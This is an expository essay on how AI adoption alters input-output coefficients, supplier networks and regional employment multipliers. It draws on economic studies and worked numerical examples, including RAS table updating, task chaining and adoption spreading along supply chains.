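One counterargument is that the list of tasks AI cannot do keeps getting shorter. Baqaee and Farhi's exact solutions show how much this matters. In the table, σ is 0.3, output starts at 1, and a growing share of tasks, weighted by cost, becomes unlimited. Workers stay in their old tasks in the middle column, while in the last column they all move, at no cost, to tasks that still need people.

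| Share of tasks in unlimited supply | Output if workers stay | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 |

Nearly all the gain comes at the end, which is why Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once the vast majority of weak links are gone. But the same table supports the optimists if AI reaches 99 percent quickly. The model treats deciding which matrix to invert as one more task, which passes to machines as soon as they can do it more cheaply than people.

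Jones and Tonetti's own history also shows how much depends on reaching new tasks. They calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines for the old tasks would have added little. (Their measure of which tasks firms automated, and when, comes from questions put to ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call that measurement "heroic".)

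The dispute is mostly about speed. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but income becomes infinite around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post on the same paper, accepts much of the approach but predicts earlier automation, with growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

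A regional forecaster doesn't have to settle this, because under either view spending moves from what AI makes plentiful to what remains scarce. The shares in an old table will therefore be too high for the first and too low for the second. A local haulier's customers, for example, may spend a rising share of their budgets on transport simply because everything else they buy has become cheap. The gap between the last two columns matters more locally than nationally, because a displaced bookkeeper could move to many other jobs across a country but may find few suitable ones within a county.

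### How easily firms substitute

Most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between ordinary inputs well below 1. Nakano and Nishimura find a mean of 0.49 across 174 US industries, with values below 1 in 86 percent of them. In the earlier example, where the price of services halves, an elasticity of 0.49 means that exporters use about 0.26 units of services per unit of output, compared with 0.20 under fixed quantities and 0.35 under fixed expenditure shares.

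Their estimates for individual industries are rough. For each industry and year, they estimate the elasticity that best reconciles the industry's costs with the prices and spending shares in the accounts. They do not try to separate firms' responses to prices from other reasons their purchases changed. The estimated elasticity is zero or negative for about 14 percent of industries, and a negative value would mean that firms buy relatively more of an input because it has become more expensive.

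Some industries seem almost unable to substitute one input for another. *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (2025) estimates an elasticity of substitution of zero between purchased inputs for eight US industries, including oil and gas extraction, petroleum products and rail transport. The estimate for oil extraction is much more precise than some of the others. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) finds an elasticity of 0.27 to 0.44 between energy and all other inputs. Leontief's assumption of fixed quantities therefore works best in the oil industry, where regional economists have used it most. That record is a poor reason to trust it for office work, since none of the eight industries is a professional service.

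Digital technology seems to loosen these limits. *The Effects of Digitalization on Production* (Schwark and Tryphonides, 2024) finds that industries with more digital capital substitute more easily between capital and labour, and also between value added (their own labour and capital) and the inputs they buy from others. The second result matters for regional multipliers because it implies that a heavily digital firm can more easily replace its own staff with an outside service, or the reverse, so its input coefficients are less stable than those of the firms on which economists learned to use the model. However, not every kind of digital capital has this effect. In *Structural economic change under the digital transformation*, Dueñas and Mandel (2026) simulate digital change with shares that respond to prices, and they caution that this evidence doesn't supply a single elasticity to use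 in a model.

Jerbashian (2024), in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, estimates how easily firms substitute between labour and capital, using data for nine European countries from 1996 to 2020. The elasticity is 0.75 between labour and traditional capital, such as buildings and machinery, and 1.19 between labour and a combination of computers, communications equipment and intellectual property (which includes software and research). When the second kind of capital becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour, firms spend about 2 percent more on it relative to wages. The same fall in the price of traditional capital would lead them to spend about 2.5 percent less on it relative to wages.

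The elasticity stays above 1 when Jerbashian groups the inputs differently. The estimate for the United States is higher, at 1.71, but it deserves little weight because it is based on 24 annual observations and changes with the starting values of the estimation.

An elasticity above 1 is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, because theirs holds fixed which tasks machines do. Once cheaper software can take over new tasks, the measured elasticity between labour and capital is higher, and it may exceed 1 even though the tasks remain poor substitutes for one another.

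US income shares reflect both forces. In Jerbashian's data, computers and communications equipment earned 2.9 percent of value added in 1997 and 1.3 percent in 2020, while intellectual property rose from 6.6 to 8.6 percent. The total barely changed, from 9.5 to 9.9 percent. A forecaster who assumed a fixed share for "digital" as a whole would have done well, but one who assumed a fixed share for hardware would have predicted more than twice the actual share.

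None of these estimates is for AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models AI as a service that firms import and pay for each period, notes that the published elasticities describe traditional capital and labour. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, takes its central value of about 0.6 from studies of whole economies and allows a range of about 0.2 to 0.8. That whole range is below 1, but a forecast for a single office may need a value above 1 if AI substitutes for labour as software did in Europe.

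### Old tables

A model with the right elasticity can still go wrong if its starting input shares are out of date, and official tables are slow to appear. BEA bases its detailed US table, which covers about 400 industries, on an economic census held every five years, in years ending in 2 and 7. The 2017 table came out in 2023, and BEA's regional multipliers still relied on it in mid-2026. The annual tables are newer but cover only about 70 broad industries. Dueñas and Mandel calibrated their world model to 2022, the latest year for which they had supply and use data, so the data almost entirely predate ChatGPT, which was released on November 30 of that year.

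Between full rebuilds of an input-output table, statisticians usually know each industry's new total sales and total purchases but not who bought what from whom. The standard way to fill in the cells is RAS, which Richard Stone and colleagues at Cambridge developed in the early 1960s. It multiplies each row of the old table by the factor that gives the correct new total, does the same for each column, and repeats until both sets of totals match.

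Suppose law firms and factories each spend $10m on software and $30m on temporary staff. Law firms then adopt AI and replace most of their temps with software, while factories change nothing. Total spending on software rises from $20m to $40m, and total spending on temps falls from $60m to $40m. RAS doubles software spending in both industries and cuts spending on temps by a third in both. Each industry's total is still $40m, so the procedure stops, even though factories changed nothing.

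| Purchases ($m) | Old table | True new figure | RAS estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms: software | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Law firms: temporary staff | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Factories: software | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Factories: temporary staff | 30 | 30 | 20 |

Every cell in the updated table is wrong, even though the totals are correct, so a multiplier calculated from it would show law firms supporting twice as many temp jobs as they do. RAS works best when a change affects all buyers about equally, as a general improvement in fuel efficiency might. AI has not affected buyers equally, because some offices can hand over much of their work to it while a sawmill can hand over little.

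The gap between tables matters more when prices change quickly. In Jerbashian's European data, computers and communications equipment became 4.6 percent cheaper a year relative to other output, or about a third cheaper over nine years. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms would then use about 24 percent more of it per unit of output than a nine-year-old table shows. If the price of an AI service instead halved every year, it would fall to one thirty-second of its starting level in the five years between economic censuses. As long as AI remained a small part of their costs, firms would use nearly six times as much per unit of output at an elasticity of 0.5, and 32 times as much at an elasticity of 1.

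RAS also cannot change a zero, because it only multiplies existing entries. If an industry bought nothing from a given supplier in the census year, every later update will show it buying nothing from that supplier, however much it now buys.

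## How buying AI creates and removes supplier links

Buying AI turns some zeros in an input-output table into positive entries. It can also push an existing entry towards zero, when a client starts doing work it used to buy from an outside firm. Elasticities of substitution describe how much more or less a firm buys from its existing suppliers, so they are little help when the list of suppliers changes.

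Four kinds of change matter here, and they move different entries.

| What happens | Entries that fall | Entries that rise |
|---|---|---|
| A firm replaces its own staff with purchased AI | Its wages and labour coefficient | Its input coefficient for AI |
| A firm replaces an outside service with AI that it runs itself | Its input coefficient for that service | Its input coefficient for AI |
| A firm hands staff work to a contractor because AI makes the work easier to specify and check | Its wages and labour coefficient | Its input coefficient for the contractor's service |
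| A few AI companies become suppliers to almost every industry | None directly | The AI row in nearly every column, and the AI industry's own purchases of computing, chips and electricity |

A national table would show the changes this way. In the table for a county that buys its AI from elsewhere, the payment appears in the bottom row with the imported materials.

### When wages become a purchase

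Service firms in the invented region cut their wage bill from 40 cents to 20 cents per unit and began paying 5 cents for AI. Unlike wages, the AI spending is a purchase from another industry, so the services column in a national table would gain an AI entry worth about 6 percent of the sector's new, lower costs.

Older kinds of automation mostly did not change the input coefficients, because the accounts record a factory's purchase of a robot as investment, which is part of final demand. AI paid for by the month or by the task counts as an input instead. *The Headless Firm* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI and company boundaries, points out that each use of an AI feature costs the vendor money, which pushes vendors towards usage-based prices. The customer's bill then rises with its output, much as an input coefficient implies.

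Jackson and Kanik (2019), in *How Automation that Substitutes for Labor Affects Production Networks*, built a model in which wages turn into input coefficients. Each industry divides its costs among tasks in fixed shares. In some tasks, a product such as software can replace workers, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Let α be such a task's share of costs, and t the fraction of spending on the task that goes to the automation product. Then

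input coefficient for the automation product = t × α

and labour keeps (1 − t) × α. As t rises from 0 to 1, the whole wage share of the task becomes a purchase from another industry.

Their simplest example has one industry making a final good and another making the automation product. The final-good industry spends half its costs on the replaceable task. Their formulas give these results as the automation producer becomes more productive:

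| Productivity of automation producer | Input coefficient for automation | Wage of replaceable workers | Wage of other workers | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| 3.0 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| 3.46 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 1.15 |

Firms don't replace workers with software all at once, even though the two are perfect substitutes in the task. Replaceable workers accept lower pay as they lose work, which keeps some of them competitive with software. Their lower pay also limits the gains from automation, so a 73 percent rise in the automation producer's productivity raises total output by only 15 percent.

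Falling wages carry the shock upstream. In the Cobb-Douglas economy with one kind of labour, a productivity gain reached customers but not suppliers. Here, replaced workers look for jobs elsewhere, which lowers wages in every industry that employs similar workers, including industries with no supply link to the one that automated.

Lower wages also delay further automation. In another of Jackson and Kanik's examples, an industry can automate two tasks. If both tasks and the remaining low-skilled work have equal weight, the technology for the second task can take over completely only once it is twice as productive as the technology for the first task was.

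As automation spreads in the model, the production network becomes denser. The Domar weights of the automation producers and of their direct and indirect suppliers rise, and no industry's weight falls. By Hulten's theorem, later improvements in those industries matter more to GDP. Like the theorem, the model assumes that everyone who loses a job finds another, so it can't forecast unemployment. It also doesn't imply that a county's own network gets denser, since a county can replace local wages with payments to a distant AI company without gaining a local supplier link.

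### Doing outside work in-house

A client that can use AI may no longer need the firm it used to hire. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, set out the choice for a company that needs q units of some service each year. An outside firm charges pₒ per unit. Doing the work in-house costs c per unit, plus a fixed F a year to maintain the expertise. If pₒ is above c, the company does the work itself when

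q ≥ F / (pₒ − c).

Suppose an outside firm charges a company $100 to review each contract, and the company could review them itself for $60 each plus $200,000 a year. In-house review is cheaper above 5,000 contracts a year. If AI cuts the in-house cost to $20 per contract, that threshold falls to 2,500. But the outside firm can buy AI too. If it lowers its price to $60, the threshold returns to 5,000 and the firm keeps its client. The theory therefore doesn't determine whether the input coefficient rises or falls.

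In US legal services, Zhang and colleagues find little sign of a move in-house. Of lawyers employed in the private sector, 29.0 percent worked outside the legal-services industry in 2024, against 28.7 percent in 2019. That is a count of lawyers rather than of work, and an in-house team with AI might take on more work without hiring. (The three researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes benchmarks of legal AI.)

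Clients seem to have moved work between outside firms. In 2025, revenue at the largest law firms grew by 13 percent while their billable hours barely changed. Demand grew faster at cheaper firms, although part of this shift began before generative AI. When a client swaps one law firm for another, the coefficient for legal services would stay the same in a national table but would change in a regional table if only one of the two firms is local.

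The evidence of replacement is stronger for freelance work. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used payment records from his employer, Ramp, which manages business spending. The share of firms' spending that went to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, each $1 cut in marketplace spending was accompanied by $0.03 more AI spending. For the next most reliant group, the increase was $0.30.

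These ratios probably overstate the savings. The sample consists of firms that were already paying for freelancers in early 2022, and some of them would have finished their projects and stopped anyway. The heaviest users were also spending an unusually large amount in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Stevens also can't see what firms spent on engineers to run the AI. AI's share of spending rose more than five times as much as the freelancers' share fell, so most of the AI spending must have replaced something else or been additional.

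Ramp's *AI's first substitution* suggests that freelancers lost work early because a client can let a contract lapse without paying severance, and because freelance tasks tend to be well defined. If so, a supplier's workers may lose work before anyone at the firm that adopts AI does, whereas in an oil bust the oil firm's own workers lose work first.

AI's effect on call centres is harder to judge. TP, formerly Teleperformance, runs customer service for other companies. Teleperformance's *Q3 2026 Revenue* (2026), a results statement from November, revised the year's revenue outlook, citing conditions in its industry, but confirmed the profit margin target. BFM Bourse's *Teleperformance abaisse ses prévisions pour 2026* reported that TP expected its revenue to fall. TP's shares dropped by 15 percent, and BFM Bourse's *Victime expiatoire de l'IA, l'ex-Teleperformance TP livre une croissance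 décevante* described the company as a victim of AI. In June, shares in its rival Concentrix had fallen by 22 percent after Concentrix issued guidance, according to BFM Bourse's *Cours de l'action divisé par trois, sortie du CAC 40*.

Share prices reflect investors' fears, and revenue can fall for several reasons. Clients may have replaced TP with their own AI, which would lower their input coefficient for call-centre services. Or TP may have automated its calls and charged less for each one, while clients bought as much as before. An input-output table in dollars shows the same fall in both cases. The difference matters to a town with a call centre, because TP can still win extra business with lower prices if it has automated its calls, but it has lost the clients who replaced it with their own AI.

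Software firms face a similar threat from clients who write their own programs with AI. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that a client that drops its software vendor in this way comes to depend directly on an AI provider, where before it depended on one only through the vendor. The client's software coefficient falls and its AI coefficient rises.

### Outsourcing work that is easier to check

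AI could also move work out of firms. A firm keeps some work in-house because it would struggle to tell a contractor exactly what it wants or to check the result. If AI makes the work easier to describe and inspect, hiring a contractor becomes more attractive. When the firm does so, its wage bill and labour coefficient fall, and its input coefficient for the contractor's industry rises.

Altindag, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Routine Work, Firm Boundaries, and the Rise of Local Supplier Entry*, write the gain from outsourcing a piece of work as

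gain = cost of managing it in-house − (contractor's price + cost of dealing with the contractor).

The cost in the last term should be low for routine work, because a client can judge it by what the contractor delivers. They test this on 722 US commuting zones between 2005 and 2019. Where the share of workers in routine occupations was 1 percentage point higher in 2005, applications to start a business rose by 27.8 more per 100,000 residents, compared with an average increase of 146. Most of the new establishments had one to four employees, and they showed no sign of being better start-ups than usual. One would expect both results if they were taking over routine tasks from larger firms. In the industries typical of zones with more routine work, contracts between businesses also began to refer more often to performance and deliverables.

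The study period ends before large language models, and Altindag and colleagues don't observe individual firms outsourcing particular jobs. Their results support the mechanism but don't measure how much AI adds to it. The mechanism also may not help local suppliers for long, because a client that can specify work well enough for a contractor can often specify it well enough for software. Ramp gives this explanation for what happened to freelancers. Contractors who have to be on site, such as cleaners and facilities staff, are safer than those who deliver a file.

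Outsourcing can make multipliers misleading. If the invented region's exporters had moved a quarter of their original staff to local contractors to do the same work, a $100m fall in exports would eliminate 150 export jobs instead of 200. Total job losses would still be 480, so the multiplier would be 3.2 instead of 2.4.

### How firms choose suppliers

Jackson and Kanik fix in advance which products can replace which workers. Two other theories let firms pick their suppliers.

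In Acemoglu and Azar (2020), in *Endogenous Production Networks*, each industry compares every possible set of suppliers and keeps the cheapest. In the Cobb-Douglas version, with prices measured relative to the wage, the cost of a set is

log unit cost = Σ (expenditure share × log price) − log productivity

where the sum covers the suppliers in the set, and productivity depends on which suppliers they are. Suppose AI would take up 5 percent of an industry's costs and raise its log productivity by 0.05. If a unit of AI costs three times as much as a unit of labour, it adds 0.05 × log 3, or 0.055, to log costs, so the industry does without it. If the price falls to 2.5 times the wage, the added cost is 0.046, and the industry buys. Its input coefficient for AI jumps from 0 to 0.05 after a 17 percent price cut. With a fixed list of suppliers, Cobb-Douglas shares would not have moved at all.

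When an industry switches to a better set of inputs, its prices fall, so other industries may start to buy from it, and their prices fall too. Acemoglu and Azar show that a small change in one industry can therefore reorganise many. The timing is very hard to forecast from past data, because an input-output table may show no change until industries reach the threshold for switching.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, when technology improves, every industry keeps its existing suppliers and may add more. One condition is that adding one input does not make others less worthwhile. AI that does the bookkeeping violates this condition because it makes an outside bookkeeper less worthwhile. In that case, industries can still be modelled as choosing the cheapest set of inputs, but a denser network is no longer guaranteed, so the result does not rule out the loss of a local accountant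 to AI.

In US input-output tables covering 61 broad industries, the average number of industries supplying each one rose from under 50 in 1963 to more than 57 in 1996. At this level of detail, most industries already bought from most others, so few new links could appear. A forecaster who wants to see AI create or remove links needs data on narrower industries or individual firms.

Oberfield (2018), in *A Theory of Input–Output Architecture*, models individual producers, each of which uses labour and one supplier. A supplier's appeal depends on its price p and on z, how productive the buyer is with that particular supplier's product. The buyer picks the supplier with the lowest

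p^α / z

where α is the weight of the purchased input in production. Take a local firm that charges 100 and suits the buyer perfectly (z = 1), and a distant one that charges 80 but fits a little worse (z = 0.95). If α is 0.1, the local firm wins, with 1.58 against 1.63. If α is 0.5, the distant firm wins, with 9.4 against 10.

When α, the weight of purchased inputs in production, is high, many buyers choose the same cheap producers, and a few "star suppliers" end up with a very large number of customers, even if costs differ only slightly between producers. Oberfield doesn't discuss AI. But as firms spend less on wages and more on AI, purchased inputs carry more weight, which in his model favours a cheap supplier over one that knows its client well. The premium law firms are a counterexample, since some of their clients evidently still pay for a firm that knows them well.

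### The same suppliers for everyone

AI companies look like star suppliers. As they sell to more industries, the AI row of a national input-output table fills with small positive numbers. The AI industry's column also changes, because the industry needs computing, chips and electricity.

The number of companies varies between stages of the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares in percent. Ten equal-sized firms give an index of 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated.

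| Market | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print leading-edge chips | 10,000 | 1.0 |

US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The markets for AI models and cloud computing are below that threshold, so a local firm that dislikes its AI provider can probably find another. But both providers are likely to depend on the same chip-packaging plant and the same maker of chip-printing machines.

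Akimitsu argues that the danger from such bottlenecks is losing the input, since a higher price for something that makes up a small part of costs hardly matters. In the invented region, if the price of AI doubled, the price model would show a unit of services costing 5 cents more and, through services, a unit of exports costing 1 cent more. If the AI stopped working, service firms would have 2,000 people to do work that used to take 4,000, and output could halve until they hired more. Every local industry that used the same AI would be disrupted at the same time, which a multiplier calculated from a shock to a single industry predicts poorly.

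### The exporters stop buying

The region's service firms have already automated and now employ 2,000 people, or 4 per million units. Suppose exporters then use AI to do half of the service work they have been buying, so their input coefficient for services falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Exports stay at 1,000 million units.

| | Services before | Services after | Trade and transport before | Trade and transport after |
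|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought by exporters | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bought by services | 0 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Final demand | 300 | 300 | 480 | 480 |
| Total output | 500 | 400 | 630 | 620 |
| Jobs | 2,000 | 1,600 | 6,300 | 6,200 |

Services lose a further 400 jobs, and trade and transport lose 100 because service firms order less from them. Exporters lose none, assuming their existing staff can run the software.

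To get the same answer from the equations, write A′ for the new grid of coefficients and subtract the old balance, x = Ax + f, from the new one:

Δx = (I − A′)⁻¹ ΔA x

where ΔA is the change in the coefficients. Here ΔA x is a loss of 100m units in the services row, so the new coefficient has the same effect on services and their suppliers as a 100m-unit fall in final demand for services. The quantity model handles that without difficulty once somebody supplies the new coefficient. With fixed coefficients, ΔA is zero, and the model predicts none of the 500 losses.

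An employment multiplier for the exporters would not help either, because it multiplies the jobs lost at the firms that adopt AI, and those firms have lost none.

The example so far leaves out what exporters save. Services cost 85 cents per unit, so the work exporters moved in-house used to cost them 8.5 cents per unit of exports. That unit sells for 97 cents. If exporters pass on the saving through lower prices, they will sell more. Every 1 percent rise in exports now supports 35 jobs: 20 among exporters, 4 in services and 11 in trade and transport. Regaining 500 jobs would take a 14 percent rise. At a price elasticity of 2, that requires a price cut of about 7 percent, so the AI must cost less than a fifth of what the service firms charged. Stevens's estimates are 3 and 30 cents per dollar saved, so only the lower one meets this condition.

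The condition is much harder to meet if exporters everywhere do the same thing. With an elasticity of 0.5, even free AI would bring back only about 150 of the 500 jobs.

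## Whether adoption of AI spreads along a supplier chain

People use AI "spreading" through a supply chain to mean two things: one industry's automation affects other industries, or those industries adopt AI themselves. Input-output models cover only the effects, because nothing in their equations makes one industry's use of AI depend on another's. The example of the invented region therefore assumed that service firms automated first and exporters followed.

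An analyst who enters new labour coefficients or input coefficients can calculate what happens to jobs, but the model has no equation for where the new values come from. Such an equation might look like

(change in uⱼ) = Σᵢ wⱼᵢuᵢ + (other causes)

where uⱼ is the share of industry j's tasks that AI does, and wⱼᵢ is the influence of industry i's adoption on industry j's. An oil bust needs no equation like this. A haulier who loses oil customers has less work, but still does it in the same way.

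For AI, the missing equation for how adoption spreads could matter more than the equations in the model. When service firms automated, trade and transport gained 72 jobs through extra sales. That gain would disappear if trade and transport firms then automated just over 1 percent of their own work.

Most of the mechanisms economists have proposed for the spread of AI work through links other than trade between firms. Using the input coefficients as a stand-in for w would instead assume that firms pick up AI from the firms they trade with.

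### Data from one task can help automate another

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, start from the idea that AI learns a task from records of the task being done. The stock of data on task j, Dⱼ, therefore grows with everything the economy produces of it. Some of that data is also useful elsewhere. A haulier's emails about late deliveries, for example, might help train software that answers complaints for a shop. With a finite list of tasks, the useful data for task i are

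Eᵢ = Σⱼ WᵢⱼDⱼ

where Wᵢⱼ measures how much data from task j help with task i. The productivity of machines in task i is proportional to Eᵢ^η, with η between 0 and 1, so each addition helps less than the last. At 0.2, the value in the paper's simulations, doubling the data raises productivity by 15 percent.

Automation can then spread from task to task. Data from one task make a second cheaper to automate, firms produce more of the second task, and the extra output generates data that help automate a third. Whether this eventually reaches every task depends on W. The entries of W² measure how much data from one task help automate another through one intermediate task, just as A² measures purchases that pass through one intermediate industry. Farboodi and colleagues call the tasks connected if, for some number of steps n, every entry of Wⁿ is above a fixed positive number. This means that data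 from each task help automate every other, at least indirectly. They prove that the share of tasks left to people then falls towards zero.

Without these spillovers, automation can stop partway. This happens when tasks substitute for one another easily enough (an elasticity above 1/η, which is 5 in the simulations) and differ enough in how much they gain from data. Machines then concentrate on the tasks that already have plenty of data.

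The connectedness condition has to hold in both directions, so the theorem doesn't apply if accountancy data help to automate haulage but haulage data help nobody else. The theorem also doesn't determine how long full automation takes. With a fixed stock of capital and η at 0.2, halving the share of tasks left to people eventually takes 15 times as long as it took to reach the share being halved. Spillovers raise the level of automation in the simulations but don't change this long-run pace. In a version where firms keep adding capital, such as data centres and robots, full automation arrives in a finite time. AI companies are building data centres quickly, so the fixed-capital version probably understates the speed of automation.

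Spillovers within a small group of tasks can delay automation elsewhere. If software tasks mostly generate data for other software tasks, their productivity rises and capital stays in software instead of moving to the rest of the economy.

W resembles an input-output table for data, but no statistical agency publishes one, and there is little reason to expect it to match A. A haulier trades with its accountant but does different work, and two accountancy firms that do nearly identical work may never trade. Farboodi and colleagues also assume that all producers share their data for free, which is hard to accept for links between firms, since a law firm can't pass its clients' files to their suppliers. Data are more likely to travel through an AI company that serves both firms, if their contracts allow it to train on their data. The improvement would reach all the AI company's customers, whether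 or not they trade with one another.

### Neighbouring steps of the same job

Within a workflow, AI may take over a step because it already does the next one. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, explain this through the time people spend checking AI's output. If one attempt takes t minutes to prompt and check and succeeds with probability q, the worker spends t/q minutes on average before getting a good result. When AI does several consecutive steps, the worker checks only the last one:

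expected time = (time to check the last step) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

One of their examples has three steps, with times that we can read as minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

A worker who picks the quicker method for each step does steps 1 and 2 by hand and step 3 with AI, which takes 35.4 minutes in total. If AI does all three steps in a chain, it gets everything right only 26 percent of the time, so the worker needs about 3.9 attempts. Each attempt takes 4 minutes to check, for a total of 15.6 minutes. The worker leaves step 2 to AI, even though AI does it badly, because doing it by hand would mean checking step 1 separately.

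The order of steps therefore matters as well as their number. In another example, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. AI takes over both of the better steps if they are next to each other, but neither if a difficult step separates them.

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined lists of the tasks in US occupations with data on which tasks people use Anthropic's Claude for. AI does about 13 percent of the tasks. It is about 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also does the one just before or just after. The gap shrinks to between 4 and 6 points when they compare tasks within families of occupations or within the same type of activity. In these comparisons, tasks two places away make no detectable difference. Runs of AI tasks are short, averaging 1.45 tasks.

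Demirer and colleagues had a language model put the tasks in order because the occupation lists don't record it. The model may have put similar tasks side by side, and similar tasks may suit AI for the same reasons. AI steps also cluster more than chance would predict in business processes whose order practitioners had recorded, but those processes contain too few comparable steps to repeat the neighbour test. They describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

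### When the next step belongs to another company

The chaining model describes a single firm, but its formula can also show the effect of splitting a workflow between companies. Suppose a supplier does the first part of the three-step workflow, its customer does the rest, and each company checks its own final step.

| Where the work changes hands | Supplier's time | Customer's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
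| No boundary | | | 15.6 |
| After step 2 | 12.3 | 4.4 | 16.7 |
| After step 1 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 35.4 |

A boundary after step 2 adds about a minute, but one after step 1 eliminates the whole saving, because checking step 1 takes as long as doing it. Chains between companies are therefore most plausible where the product exchanged is quick to check, like an electronic invoice that the customer's software can match to an order.

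A supplier and its customer have reasons to keep the check between them, even though skipping it could save time. A check at the end of a chain of tasks shows that something went wrong, but not which step failed. Inside one firm, the worker can run the chain again, but between two firms somebody has to pay for the failure, so both want evidence of what the supplier delivered. A contract may also forbid the supplier from putting the customer's data into an AI system. The evidence on neighbouring tasks within an occupation therefore gives little reason to expect AI to spread from a supplier to its customer in the same way.

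### Adoption costs and firm size

Large customers often adopt AI before their smaller suppliers, even when neither influences the other. Suppose it costs $100,000 to train a camera system to inspect a type of part, and the system saves 2 cents per part. It pays for itself within a year at a firm that handles more than 5 million parts a year. A customer that handles 20 million installs it immediately, while a supplier that makes 2 million waits until the training cost falls below $40,000. Both firms are responding to the same falling price, although adoption appears to have spread from the customer to the supplier.

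Lashkari, Li and colleagues (*AI and Scale*, 2026) build a model around fixed costs like these and apply it to computer vision, software that interprets images. They project that 23 percent of US firms, accounting for 60 percent of employment, will use computer vision by 2035. The average adopter would then have about five times as many workers as the average non-adopter. In their model, scale explains about 63 percent of the variation in AI's cost advantage across tasks.

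Larger firms also lead in current AI adoption, but by less than in the computer-vision projection, perhaps because a firm can subscribe to a chatbot without training a model. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a US Census Bureau survey, 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. The firms using AI were on average about twice as large as the others. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) finds that differences between sectors don't explain the higher adoption among large firms across 15 OECD countries.

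In the New York Fed's August 2026 business surveys, firms that hadn't adopted AI cited cost less often than any other reason, according to Liberty Street Economics. More than a third worried about privacy or security, a similar share worried about accuracy, and about a third lacked staff with the right skills. Hiring or training such staff is also partly a fixed cost, so these answers are consistent with the scale theory. But they suggest that cheaper computing alone won't lead many small suppliers to adopt AI.

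### Pressure and learning from customers

Customers can influence their suppliers more directly by asking for a share of the savings from AI. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi have asked their outside lawyers why faster work hasn't led to lower bills, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026). The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) describes similar demands on Accenture and the Big Four accountancy firms. *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh, 2026) reports that clients of Indian outsourcing companies want more work for less money. Some clients are renegotiating before their contracts expire because AI has reduced the time and staff the work needs, according to *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026).

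These reports are better evidence about prices than about adoption. A supplier that has to charge less has a reason to automate more, but many of these suppliers were using AI before their clients complained.

CUHK Business School's *Beyond cargo, supply chain also transfers AI* describes a study of US listed companies by Cen, Han, Qiu and Wu, who measured AI adoption by counting employees with AI skills between 2009 and 2019. When a firm's main customers hired more of these employees, the firm tended to do the same a year later. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the real suppliers with firms that had no connection to the customer. The pattern was stronger when suppliers had hired managers from the customer and when the two firms were close together. The researchers conclude that suppliers mostly learned from their customers, rather than adopting AI to please them.

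Jiao, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Publishing to Coordinate*, propose a different reason. A supplier that builds an AI system around one customer's needs loses much of its investment if the customer leaves or changes plans, and a contract can't cover every possibility. When the customer publishes AI research, its suppliers can see that it is committed to AI and can use the published methods. In data for 2014–2019, a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's AI publications was followed by a 7.1 percent rise in its suppliers' AI staff the next year. The firm's own customers, business partners and competitors showed no such change. Nor did suppliers' AI staff rise after an increase in the firm's AI patents, which restrict what suppliers can copy.

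Cen and colleagues find that a customer's own number of AI staff predicts its suppliers' later hiring, but Jiao and colleagues find that it doesn't. The results may differ because Jiao and colleagues also account for the customer's publications and the suppliers' existing AI staff. Both samples end before ChatGPT's release, when adopting AI usually meant hiring specialists to build it. In the later study, most of the firms' suppliers had no AI staff. A supplier that can now buy an AI subscription has less need to learn from its customer's engineers.

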